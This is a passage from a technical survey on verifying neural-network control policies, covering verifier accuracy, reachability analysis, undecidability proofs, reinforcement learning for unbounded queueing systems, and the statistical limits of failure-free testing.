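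But the tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug, but the fourth-placed tool gave 94 and the winner gave one. The winner's error came from a set of questions in which the designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for proofs from a verifier called Marabou. It uses Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear inequalities is contradictory, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious falsehood, such as $0 \le -1$. The checker only has to confirm the arithmetic. The competition does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues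 would like it to eventually.

### Finding every unsafe input

Enumeration computes the set of inputs in $X$ that lead to a forbidden output. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this set distinguishes a single bad input from a large bad region, and an engineer can use it to retrain the policy or decide where to override it. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a problem like 3-SAT rather than finding one.

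Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones. PREMAP uses linear relaxation, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also rely on random samples. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method finds. VCAS is a system for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending. In Dubins rejoin, an aircraft must join another in formation.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
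|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than the exact method, but it missed nearly a tenth of the unsafe region. An engineer who overrides the policy only where RF-ProVe finds a problem would leave the policy in control of the part it missed. The approximate methods are therefore good at finding faults but poor at certifying that none remain.

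### Policies with memory or attention

Many policies receive only part of the system's state, so they also have to use information from earlier observations. A recurrent network stores this information in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses together with the current observation. Checking one decision then means covering a set of hidden states as well as a set of observations, and it is hard to determine which hidden states can occur.

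Suppose the tank's controller remembers the previous temperature. The previous and current temperatures both lie between 45 and 85 °C, but the toy tank never warms by more than 3 degrees or cools by more than 2 in one step, so only about 12 percent of the pairs in that range are possible. A verifier that considers every pair might return a counterexample in which the temperature jumps from 45 to 85 °C, which is worthless because the tank can't do that. In a trained network, the possible hidden states form a much less regular set, and nobody has a formula for it.

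One alternative is to start from a known hidden state and unroll the network, with one copy for each step. Eliyahu and colleagues note that using $t$ copies of a network with $n$ units raises the worst case for verification from $2^n$ to $2^{tn}$. A 50-unit network that runs every three minutes would need 480 copies, or 24,000 units, to cover one day.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how often a possible hidden state leads to a bad action. The method records hidden states during training, trains a classifier to recognise plausible ones, and then tests the policy on random hidden states that the classifier accepts. The tested policies steered through grids with obstacles. On a 4×4 grid, the method estimated that 1.4 percent of decisions were bad, which agreed with a slower method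 based on linear relaxation. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.9 percent, mostly because of hidden states that never arise. The slower method took 216 seconds on this grid and 1,051 seconds on an 8×8 grid, and it had not finished a 16×16 grid after 45 minutes. Once the classifier was trained, sampling took less than 0.03 seconds on each grid.

The faster method gives a weaker answer. On the largest grid the estimate was 0.79 percent, with an error margin of 2.61 percentage points at 99 percent confidence, so the result does not establish whether bad decisions exist. The estimate also holds only if training covered the histories that will occur in use.

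Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use attention, which weights parts of the history by their relevance. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it applies the softmax function, which contains exponentials. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so fixing an activation pattern no longer produces a linear program. Splitting the input range also helps less. For example, the maximum of $x(1 - x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 is 1/4. Intervals give an upper limit of 1, which falls to 1/2 with two equal parts, 3/8 with four and 5/16 with eight. Further splitting improves the limit but never makes it exact, whereas a ReLU unit is exactly linear on either side of a single split. A transformer policy may also take in histories of different lengths, so we again have to decide which histories are possible.

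The competition included 200 properties to check on two small image transformers with two or three layers. The overall winner proved 123 of them. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the designers of this set had already removed most properties with counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

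Most of these methods reason about exact real numbers, so rounding in the deployed network's floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof. Suppose the last layer of the tank's network adds $2^{24}$ to the heater power $u$ and then subtracts it again. A proof that the heater runs at full power below 65 °C holds in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the power is always 0 and the tank goes cold. The heater would work if the program subtracted the two constants first and then added $u$.

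This network had to be designed deliberately. In ordinary networks rounding errors are usually tiny, and they matter when an output lies very close to a limit. Such cases also arise in the competition, where earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output met the counterexample's conditions only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still received its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases may still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

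A verifier can allow for rounding in the limits it calculates, as the third-placed tool, PyRAT, does on ordinary processors. A more thorough option is to verify the program that computes the network instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to evaluate eight general software verifiers. It argues that existing verification methods for neural networks cannot rule out faults in the program.

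## Why does unlimited running time in an unbounded state space defeat general verification?

To determine whether a heating plant can ever leave its range, an engineer has to check every possible trajectory of the closed loop, not just single decisions, and these trajectories have no final step.

### Following every trajectory at once

The reachable set $X_t$ contains every state the loop can be in after $t$ steps, given the allowed starting states and disturbances. If $F$ stands for one step of the policy and the system together, then $X_{t+1} = F(X_t)$. For example, if the toy tank starts between 60 and 70 °C, its reachable set after one step is 61 to 70 °C.

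Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation to find. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to compute a somewhat larger set that certainly contains $X_1$, apply the same step to that set, and so on. The resulting sets form a tube around all the trajectories. If the tube contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe, but an unsafe state in the tube may be one that the loop never reaches.

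The excess in these sets can build up quickly. Suppose a tool records that the heater power is between 0 and 1 but doesn't track how the power depends on the temperature. From a range of 60 to 70 °C, it computes a next range of 58 to 73 °C. Each further step extends the range by another 2 degrees at the bottom and 3 at the top. After six steps, or 18 minutes, the upper end is 88 °C and the tool raises an alarm, although the tank provably stays within its allowed range forever.

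The shape of the sets also matters. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. A square of starting states keeps its size, but a tool that stores only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a new box, whose sides are $\sqrt{2}$ times longer at each step. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

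In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) think this "wrapping error" is probably why a rival tool with more flexible shapes did better than their tool, CLIPPER, on three problems with turning vehicles. CLIPPER first computes a box for each step. If the boxes are too loose, it expresses later states directly in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves the dependence between steps, and splits the problem where necessary.

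CLIPPER was tested on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. It certified six of the eight systems that meet their specifications and computed reachable sets for the four that do not. None of the six tools in the comparison could handle a quadrotor with 12 variables or a docking spacecraft with only four. At the heating plant, 50 steps would cover only two and a half hours.

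Exact methods avoid false alarms, but their running time can grow steeply with the horizon. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues checked a system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions (*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, 2020). The pilot could respond with any of three accelerations at each step, which gives 729 sequences over six steps. For one descending aircraft, proving safety took 0.6 seconds at the first step and 797 seconds at the sixth. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that automatic closed-loop tools usually give guarantees only for bounded time, and that their performance degrades rapidly as the system or the horizon grows.

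A verification tool can cover unlimited running time by computing the reachable states step by step until a further step adds no new ones. But Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* that this may never happen. For example, an unheated tank might lose half of its excess over a room temperature of 20 °C at each step. From 60 °C it cools to 40, 30, 25 and 22.5 °C, and every later step also brings a new temperature. The range from 20 to 60 °C covers all of these temperatures, because no step leads out of it. Finding such a set is hard for a complicated system.

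### Cutting the state space into cells

Another approach divides the state space into finitely many cells. A program computes which cells the loop could enter next from each cell, then searches the resulting graph for a path from a starting cell to an unsafe one. This search always finishes, even if the loop runs forever, because the graph is finite. It can raise false alarms, since a path through the cells may combine steps that no single trajectory takes.

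The number of cells, like the number of entries in a Q-learning table, grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. Ten variables with 100 bins each give $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ cells. A computer processing a billion cells per second would need about 3,200 years, and storing one bit per cell would take 12.5 exabytes. Using fine cells only where they are needed can greatly reduce the number for some problems, but not in the worst case.

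A variable with no upper limit cannot be divided into a finite number of equal cells. An engineer could put all values above 1,000 into one last cell, but this loses information that a proof may need. Suppose a queue shrinks by one customer at every step. From the cell "more than 1,000", the next state is either exactly 1,000 or still in the same cell. The graph therefore includes a path that stays in this cell forever, so the search cannot prove that the queue ever gets shorter than 1,000, although it always does.

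### A policy that runs a program

Better tools might overcome some of these difficulties, but one limit applies to every possible tool. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer to every instance in finite time. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. If an algorithm could always do this, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to the program's own code, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so no such algorithm can exist.

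Researchers already knew that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that, with a ReLU network as the controller, reachability is undecidable even for a plant that only passes the network's output back as the next state.

The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, and its memory is two counters that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (leaving zero unchanged), jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop the machine. Unless it jumps or stops, the machine goes on to the next instruction. Two counters are enough for any computation, because one can store several numbers, for example as $2^i 3^j 5^k$,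 while the other serves as scratch space. Marvin Minsky showed in a 1967 textbook that the halting problem is undecidable for these machines too.

Three numbers describe the machine completely at any moment: the current line $p$ and the counters $a$ and $b$. Take a program with three lines:

- Line 0: add 1 to $a$.
- Line 1: if $b$ is zero, jump to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

A ReLU network can compute the machine's next state from its current one. It first needs to test which line is active. One formula that does this for line $\ell$ is

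$$t_\ell = \text{ReLU}(p - \ell + 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(p - \ell) + \text{ReLU}(p - \ell - 1),$$

which is 1 when $p = \ell$ and 0 when $p$ is any other whole number. The next state is then

$$a' = a + t_0, \qquad b' = b, \qquad p' = p + t_0 + t_1 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(t_1 - b).$$

On line 0, $t_0$ adds 1 to the counter $a$ and moves the machine to line 1. On line 1, $t_1$ would move it to line 2, but if $b$ is zero, the last term subtracts 2 and sends it back to line 0. On line 2, both tests are 0, so nothing changes. An instruction to subtract 1 from $a$ on line $\ell$ would be $a' = \text{ReLU}(a - t_\ell)$, which keeps the counter from going below zero.

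Schilling and Zimmermann construct such a network for any two-counter program. They build a small group of units for each instruction and run all the groups in parallel. The group for the current line carries out its instruction, while the others return the three numbers unchanged. The output layer then subtracts the surplus copies.

The plant passes the output back to the network, so running the closed loop runs the program. If we call a state unsafe when $p$ is the number of the "stop" line, the loop reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program halts. A verifier that could decide reachability for every ReLU policy would let us solve the halting problem by translating any program into a network and checking it. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such verifier can exist. The result holds even for a single starting state and networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden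 layers and whole-number weights.

Unbounded counters like those in a two-counter machine are common in models of ordinary systems, where they represent queues. Stability can be undecidable in these models even when they contain no neural network. *On deciding stability of multiclass queueing networks under buffer priority scheduling policies* (2007) proves that no algorithm can decide whether queueing networks are stable when each station serves its queues in a fixed order of priority, even if all arrival and service times are known exactly. *Computing stationary probability distributions and large deviation rates for constrained random walks* recounts a similar result for a single station whose priorities depend on the current queue lengths.

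### Why a bounded state may not help

The counters in the proof can grow without limit. Bounding them makes verification possible if they hold whole numbers. If a program has 100 lines and neither counter can exceed a million, the machine has about $10^{14}$ possible states. A loop without disturbances must return to an earlier state within that many steps, and then it repeats. Simulating $10^{14}$ steps therefore shows whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. With disturbances, a graph search over the same states can determine this.

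In principle, the same argument applies to any digital computer, because its memory is finite. But three 32-bit numbers have $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, combinations, which is far too many to search exhaustively even though the question is decidable. The physical plant is also not a digital computer, and models of it normally use real numbers.

For real numbers, a bound is not enough. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, considers linear systems under the control of a ReLU network,

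$$x' = Ax + B\psi(x),$$

where $\psi$ is the network and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The question is whether the system is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that every trajectory converges to zero and that trajectories starting close to zero stay close. Korda proves that this is undecidable.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Blondel, Bournez and colleagues about systems of the form $x' = \text{sat}(Dx)$. Here $D$ is a matrix, and the function sat clips each number to the range from −1 to 1. They showed that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for all such systems. Korda observed that two ReLU units can do the clipping:

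$$\text{sat}(z) = \text{ReLU}(z + 1) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1) - 1.$$

Setting $A$ to zero and $B$ to the identity matrix lets the network compute the whole next state, so any algorithm for Korda's problem would also solve the undecidable one.

After one step, every coordinate of a clipped system's state lies between −1 and 1. All such systems are therefore stable in the weaker sense that their long-run average distance from zero stays finite. But no algorithm can decide in general whether they settle at zero.

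A box can hold an unlimited amount of memory because a real number has infinitely many digits. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show how a ReLU loop can use them. They store a string of bits as a number between 0 and 1 in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a ReLU network read the first bit as

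$$4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.75).$$

Multiplying the number by 4 and subtracting the digit then brings the next digit to the front. With one such number storing the tape to the left of the reading position and another storing the tape to the right, the loop can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a computer.

The network has only four units in each layer and keeps its state in a four-dimensional box. Most points in the box do not encode a string of bits, and a run starting from one of them could otherwise reach the unsafe set by accident. The fourth number in the state prevents this. It starts at zero, becomes positive as soon as the loop reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The unsafe set includes only states where this number is still zero.

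For this class of networks, reachability is undecidable without a time limit. A limit makes it decidable, but how hard it is depends on how the input specifies the limit. If the input represents $T$ steps by $T$ separate marks, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for a single decision. If the input gives $T$ as a binary number, which needs only 30 digits for a billion steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

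| Possible states | Fixed number of steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, such as counters with a limit | Decidable | Decidable, but often far too large |
| Real numbers in a box | Decidable if the plant is piecewise linear | Undecidable in general |
| Whole numbers without a limit | Decidable if the plant is piecewise linear | Undecidable in general |

The construction in a box requires perfect precision. Each shift multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to the full width of the box within ten steps. Noise in a real plant would destroy the computation. However, *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that several stability questions over unlimited time remain undecidable even with a numerical tolerance.

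Replacing the neural network with a more traditional controller would not avoid the problem either. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves the same limit for model predictive control, a standard method that makes a short plan at every step and carries out its first action. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, used the AI systems ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to prove that no algorithm can decide whether systems of polynomial differential equations that start near an equilibrium stay near it. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves a related result about whether all trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

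### What undecidability does not rule out

Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that works for every system, but a particular system may still be verifiable. The counter $a$ in the three-line program above grows without limit, yet we can prove that the program never stops. The counter $b$ starts at zero and no instruction changes it, so line 1 always jumps back to line 0. Some whole classes of systems are also easy to verify. For example, queueing networks in which no customer returns to an earlier station are stable under any policy that keeps the stations busy whenever there is work, provided that no station has more work than it can handle. The toy tank and the repaired cruise controllers of Kresse and colleagues also have proofs that cover unlimited running time.

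Restricting the policy may also help. Bournez and colleagues point out that their loop has to magnify small differences to read digits, and they conjecture that reachability becomes easier for loops that never increase the distance between two states. The toy tank has this property, because two different temperatures never move further apart when given the same draw. A loop that halves every distance at each step also limits the build-up of over-approximation error, because an excess of 1 degree per step never adds up to more than 2 degrees.

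Over a fixed number of steps, a piecewise-linear plant and a ReLU policy together form a single piecewise-linear function, so the exact methods for a single decision still apply. Akintunde and colleagues prove that verifying safety over such a horizon is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a counterexample is easy to check. Many practical failures of verification occur in this bounded setting. The quadrotor that none of the six tools could verify had a horizon of 50 steps, so unlimited running time cannot have been the reason.

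Finding a violation is also easier than proving safety. If a loop without disturbances reaches an unsafe state from a given start, an exact simulation will eventually find it. If the loop is safe, the simulation runs forever, and its output never rules out a later violation. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this search from a single start to infinite sets of starting states, for plants that switch between several linear modes. Their procedure checks all one-step trajectories, then all two-step trajectories, and so on, so it finds any violation in finite time.

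No comparable procedure can confirm every safe system. If one existed, an engineer could run it alongside the search for violations, and one of the two would always finish, which would make reachability decidable. Any sound automatic proof method must therefore fail on some safe systems. Korda draws a similar conclusion about an automated search for stability proofs, which can be repeated with ever larger formulas. A failed search does not show that the system is unstable, and no algorithm can calculate in advance how large the formulas must be.

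## What do policies learn when the state can grow without limit?

Queues are the standard example of a system whose state has no upper limit. In such a system, both training and verification can fail.

Suppose one server looks after two queues. At each step the server picks a queue. If a job is waiting there, the server completes it with probability 0.3 in queue 1 and 0.8 in queue 2. Meanwhile, a new job joins queue 1 with probability 0.2 and queue 2 with probability 0.1. The state is the pair of queue lengths, and the cost $c_t$ at step $t$ is the total number of waiting jobs. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, use this problem as their main example. They call a policy $\pi$ stable if its long-run average cost is finite:

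$$J(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] < \infty.$$

Stability is easy to achieve here. A job in queue 1 needs 3.33 steps of service on average and a job in queue 2 needs 1.25, so new arrivals bring $0.2 \times 3.33 + 0.1 \times 1.25 = 0.79$ steps of work per step. The server removes an average of one step of work whenever it picks a non-empty queue. As long as it never picks an empty queue while the other has jobs, the backlog shrinks by an average of 0.21 steps of work per step. The best policy is also simple. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) notes that a server that can always reach every queue should serve the non-empty queue with the highest service probability, which here means queue 2 whenever it has a job.

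A server that chooses between the two queues by coin flip is unstable. It serves queue 1 in half the steps, so it completes an average of 0.15 jobs per step from that queue while 0.2 arrive. After 100,000 steps, about 5,000 jobs are waiting.

An optimal policy has the lowest possible $J$, so if any policy is stable, the optimal one is too. But a policy that training has only moved closer to the optimum may still be unstable. The training data cannot show that $J$ is infinite, because the average cost over any finite period is finite.

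### Why plain training drifted away

Pavse and colleagues tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They started from a random policy and updated it every 200 steps during one continuous run, with no resets to short queues. The main experiments covered three versions of the two-queue problem and three versions of a two-server network, with 20 runs of each. Plain PPO was unstable in all six.

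In a separate test on the two queues, about 40 percent of PPO's actions served an empty queue. Choosing a queue by coin flip would do so nearly as often, on 37.5 percent of steps, because it would send the server to queue 2 on 50 percent of steps when that queue needs it on only 12.5 percent.

One cause is noise in credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to which costs. Suppose queue 1 has jobs and queue 2 is empty. Serving queue 1 reduces the total number of jobs in 21.6 percent of steps and increases it in 20.2 percent, because services often fail and new jobs keep arriving. Serving the empty queue leaves the total unchanged in 72 percent of steps, so in a small sample it can look like the safer choice.

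The other cause is extrapolation. As the queues grow, the network has to choose actions at lengths that never occurred in training. A network trained on lengths near 10 can be badly wrong at 10,000, and a queue that keeps growing supplies few samples at any one length. Bad actions lead to states where the network's estimates are worse, which causes more bad actions.

### A cost that penalises drift

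Pavse and colleagues' remedy, STOP (for "stability and optimality"), addresses both causes. It adds a term to the cost of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$c(s') + \ell(s') - \ell(s).$$

Here $\ell$ is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that a stabilising policy should reduce on average. One choice is the sum of squared queue lengths. If queue 1 has 100 jobs, completing one lowers $\ell$ by 199 and a new arrival raises it by 201, while the plain cost is about 100 either way. Before any updates, the estimated penalty for serving an empty queue was 0.09 standard deviations with the plain cost and 0.25 with the extra term.

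The extra term need not change which policy is best. Over $T$ steps, the differences add up to the last value of $\ell$ minus the first, so their expected average approaches zero as $T$ grows if the policy keeps the expected value of $\ell$ bounded. Pavse and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same if they all keep this expected value bounded.

To reduce extrapolation, STOP also feeds the network $\ln(x + 1)$ in place of each queue length $x$. This turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2. An S-shaped function would bring the two even closer, to 0.99995 and 1, but the network could then hardly distinguish them.

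In the two-queue test, STOP with the quadratic term alone soon stopped serving empty queues. After 100,000 steps, its total was at most 20 jobs with probability 0.95, while the plain PPO agent's total was never that low. When the server sometimes could not connect to a queue, squeezing the state without STOP's extra cost left the system unstable, and the extra cost alone performed much worse than the two together.

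Pavse and colleagues compared STOP with MaxWeight, a rule that serves the queue with the largest product of length and service rate. Walton and Xu (2021), in *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues*, explain that MaxWeight stabilises a network whenever any policy can, without knowing the arrival rates. But *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (2025) points out that MaxWeight often fails to minimise the average cost, so a learned policy may do better. STOP beat MaxWeight or came close in four of the six main settings, although it had to learn the service rates' effects from experience. The results depended on the choice of $\ell$. Cubes of the queue lengths worked fairly well across the settings, but first and fifth powers did so in only two or three.

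Every algorithm, including MaxWeight, was unstable in the network with the heaviest load, but this may not be a failure of learning. According to the rates listed in the paper, one kind of job arrives at a rate of 0.8, and the only server that can handle it completes jobs at a rate of at most 0.8. If the simulation used these rates, no policy could have kept that queue's average length finite.

STOP also succeeded where plain PPO failed in a traffic simulator that holds only about 100 cars per lane, so the difficulty can arise in large bounded systems too.

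All of this evidence comes from finite runs, and a flat cost curve does not prove that a trained network is stable. A queue that grew by one job every 10,000 steps would gain only ten jobs in 100,000 steps. A policy might also choose well with up to 1,000 jobs in the system but badly with more. Random arrivals would eventually push the total past 1,000, and it might never come back. The theorem about the extra cost doesn't rule out either problem, since it covers only perfectly optimal policies. No general algorithm can check every trained network, because stability is undecidable for broad classes of queueing systems.

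### Learning only while the queues are short

When queues are extremely long, an engineer can use a simple stabilising rule instead of relying on the network. The rule keeps the average cost finite, but that alone is a weak guarantee. If the server chose by coin flip below a threshold of 10,000 jobs and followed the best policy above it, the system would count as stable even though the total would climb to about 10,000 jobs and stay near there.

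Liu and colleagues have a stronger result for their method, RL-QN. The method uses a hypothetical copy of the system in which each queue holds at most $U$ jobs and drops any further arrivals. In some episodes, the server acts at random while the queues are short, and the algorithm uses the resulting data to estimate the transition probabilities. In the other episodes, the algorithm computes the best policy for the estimated copy and applies it while the queues are short. Whenever the queues are long, the server follows a known rule, such as serving the longest queue. Random episodes become rarer as training continues.

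The theorem states that the expected average backlog per episode eventually exceeds the true optimum by at most a term of order

$$\frac{U^{k}}{e^{U}},$$

where the power $k$ depends on the system. The numerator limits how much a spell of long queues can cost, and the denominator reflects how rare such spells are. With $k = 3$, the ratio is 0.045 at $U = 10$ and 0.000016 at $U = 20$, though an unknown constant multiplies it.

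The proof needs four assumptions. The known rule must reduce long queues on average, and so must the best policy for the capped copy. The expected time to get from one state to another must grow no faster than a power of the distance between them. Small errors in the estimated probabilities must not change which policy is optimal. This last condition fails if two actions are equally good, because a tiny error can then change which one looks better. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds for the average over the whole run.

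In a simulation with two queues, the average backlog settled at 2.38 jobs for $U = 5$ and at 2.24 for both $U = 10$ and $U = 20$. With $U = 8$, the average backlog was 23 percent lower than under the longest-queue rule. But RL-QN stores its policy as a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of queues, so larger problems need approximations or special structure.

### Convergence with infinitely many states

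Standard convergence theory assumes finitely many states and bounded rewards, and neither assumption holds when the cost is the length of a queue that can grow without limit. *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks* (2025) notes that most guarantees for unbounded rewards depend on strict conditions, such as a rapidly decaying discount factor or linear dynamics.

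Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the instability of local learning algorithms* that even Q-learning with a table can let queues grow forever in certain two-queue problems if its starting values are unfavourable. In one of their examples, a server works slowly while both queues have jobs and quickly once one is empty. Suppose one job per minute arrives at each queue, and the server completes 1.1 jobs per minute when slow and 12 when fast. The system is stable if the server always gives priority to the same queue, because that queue keeps emptying and the server then speeds up. If the server sometimes prioritises one queue and sometimes the other, both stay occupied, and the queues grow because it completes only 1.1 jobs for every two that arrive.

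Q-learning starts with such a mixture if its initial values don't favour either action. Each new state still has its initial values, so the values learned for shorter queues don't affect which action Q-learning chooses there. If the mixture makes the queues grow, the system keeps entering new states and may never return to the old ones, which it would have to do for Q-learning to converge.

Ayesta and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of a load-balancing problem, each for 10,000 steps. The queues grew whether the step size was constant or shrinking, and they also grew under costs that the theorem does not cover. These simulations are weaker evidence than the theorem because they used a discount factor of 0.1, which makes the learner extremely short-sighted.

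Positive results usually assume some form of stability. In *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL*, Murthy, Maguluri and colleagues (2024) study natural policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions with low estimated long-run costs. They require every policy that training might produce to reduce long queues on average, and they ensure this by mixing in MaxWeight. When the total queue length is $n$, the learned policy acts with probability $\min(1, 1/(\lambda n))$ and MaxWeight acts otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the learned policy chooses every action up to 100 jobs, but only one in a hundred on average at 10,000 jobs.

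The algorithm also uses a smaller step size in states with longer queues, because the total cost of clearing a queue grows with the square of its length. Under the best policy for the two-queue example, clearing 100 jobs from queue 1 takes about 1,600 time steps with 50 jobs waiting on average, for a total cost of 80,000. Clearing 1,000 jobs costs 100 times as much. Since queues can grow without limit, a single step size small enough for every length would have to be zero.

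After $T$ updates, the average gap to the best policy in the class is at most $a/\sqrt{T} + b$, where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $T$. More updates do not reduce $b$, because it comes from errors in the estimated costs. Murthy and colleagues assume that these errors are bounded and acknowledge that the theory of learning such estimates with infinitely many states is not well developed.

Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, train a policy without estimating a cost for every state. Their algorithm changes the policy's weights at random and moves in that direction if the average cost falls. The learned policy is used only below a hard threshold. Above it, the system switches to back-pressure, a variant of MaxWeight that also accounts for the queues a job will join next. They prove that the system is stable however badly the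 learned policy is trained, provided that no server is overloaded and at least one server works whenever there are jobs.

The proof uses the squared queue lengths. With $N$ queues, back-pressure changes their sum by at most

$$-2\delta n + 4N^2$$

per step on average, where $n$ is the total number of jobs and $\delta$ is the amount by which every arrival rate could rise before the servers reached full capacity. In the two-queue example, $\delta$ is about 0.045, so the bound guarantees a decrease only above 176 jobs.

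The convergence result is weaker because it guarantees only that the algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point, and it assumes that the algorithm can compute each policy's average cost exactly. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues estimated that cost from ten simulated runs. They also left out the threshold because their policies already appeared stable, so the stability theorem does not cover the networks they tested.

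One version of their algorithm had the lowest average cost in three of four networks. In a network with nine servers, it averaged 69.3 waiting jobs, against 71.1 for PPO and 77.5 for MaxWeight. The queues did not keep growing under PPO, unlike in Pavse and colleagues' experiments. All the learned policies started as imitations of a randomised MaxWeight, and none could send a server to an empty queue while another of its queues had jobs. This restriction guarantees stability in the two-queue example, whatever the policy learns, but not in networks with several servers.

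## Can testing stand in for proof?

Most trained policies have no proven guarantees, so the case for using them rests on tests, as it did for the queue schedulers that appeared stable in simulation but were not proved to be. Trials without a failure support a definite claim about the failure rate if they are independent and resemble later use.

### What failure-free trials establish

Suppose a controller fails on any given day with probability $p$, independently of other days. It then gets through $n$ days without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

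$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A plant that has run for 300 days without failure could therefore still fail on one day in a hundred. Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Estimating a failure probability to within 0.1 percentage points took about 1.8 million simulated days, but 3,000 days without a failure are enough to show that it is at most 0.1%. Showing that a controller fails on at most one day in a million still takes about 3 million failure-free days, or about 8,200 years. If one failure occurs, the bound after $n$ days rises to 4.7/$n$, and the test has to run for 4.7 million days in total.

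In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than that would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to show that self-driving cars cause no more injuries than human drivers.

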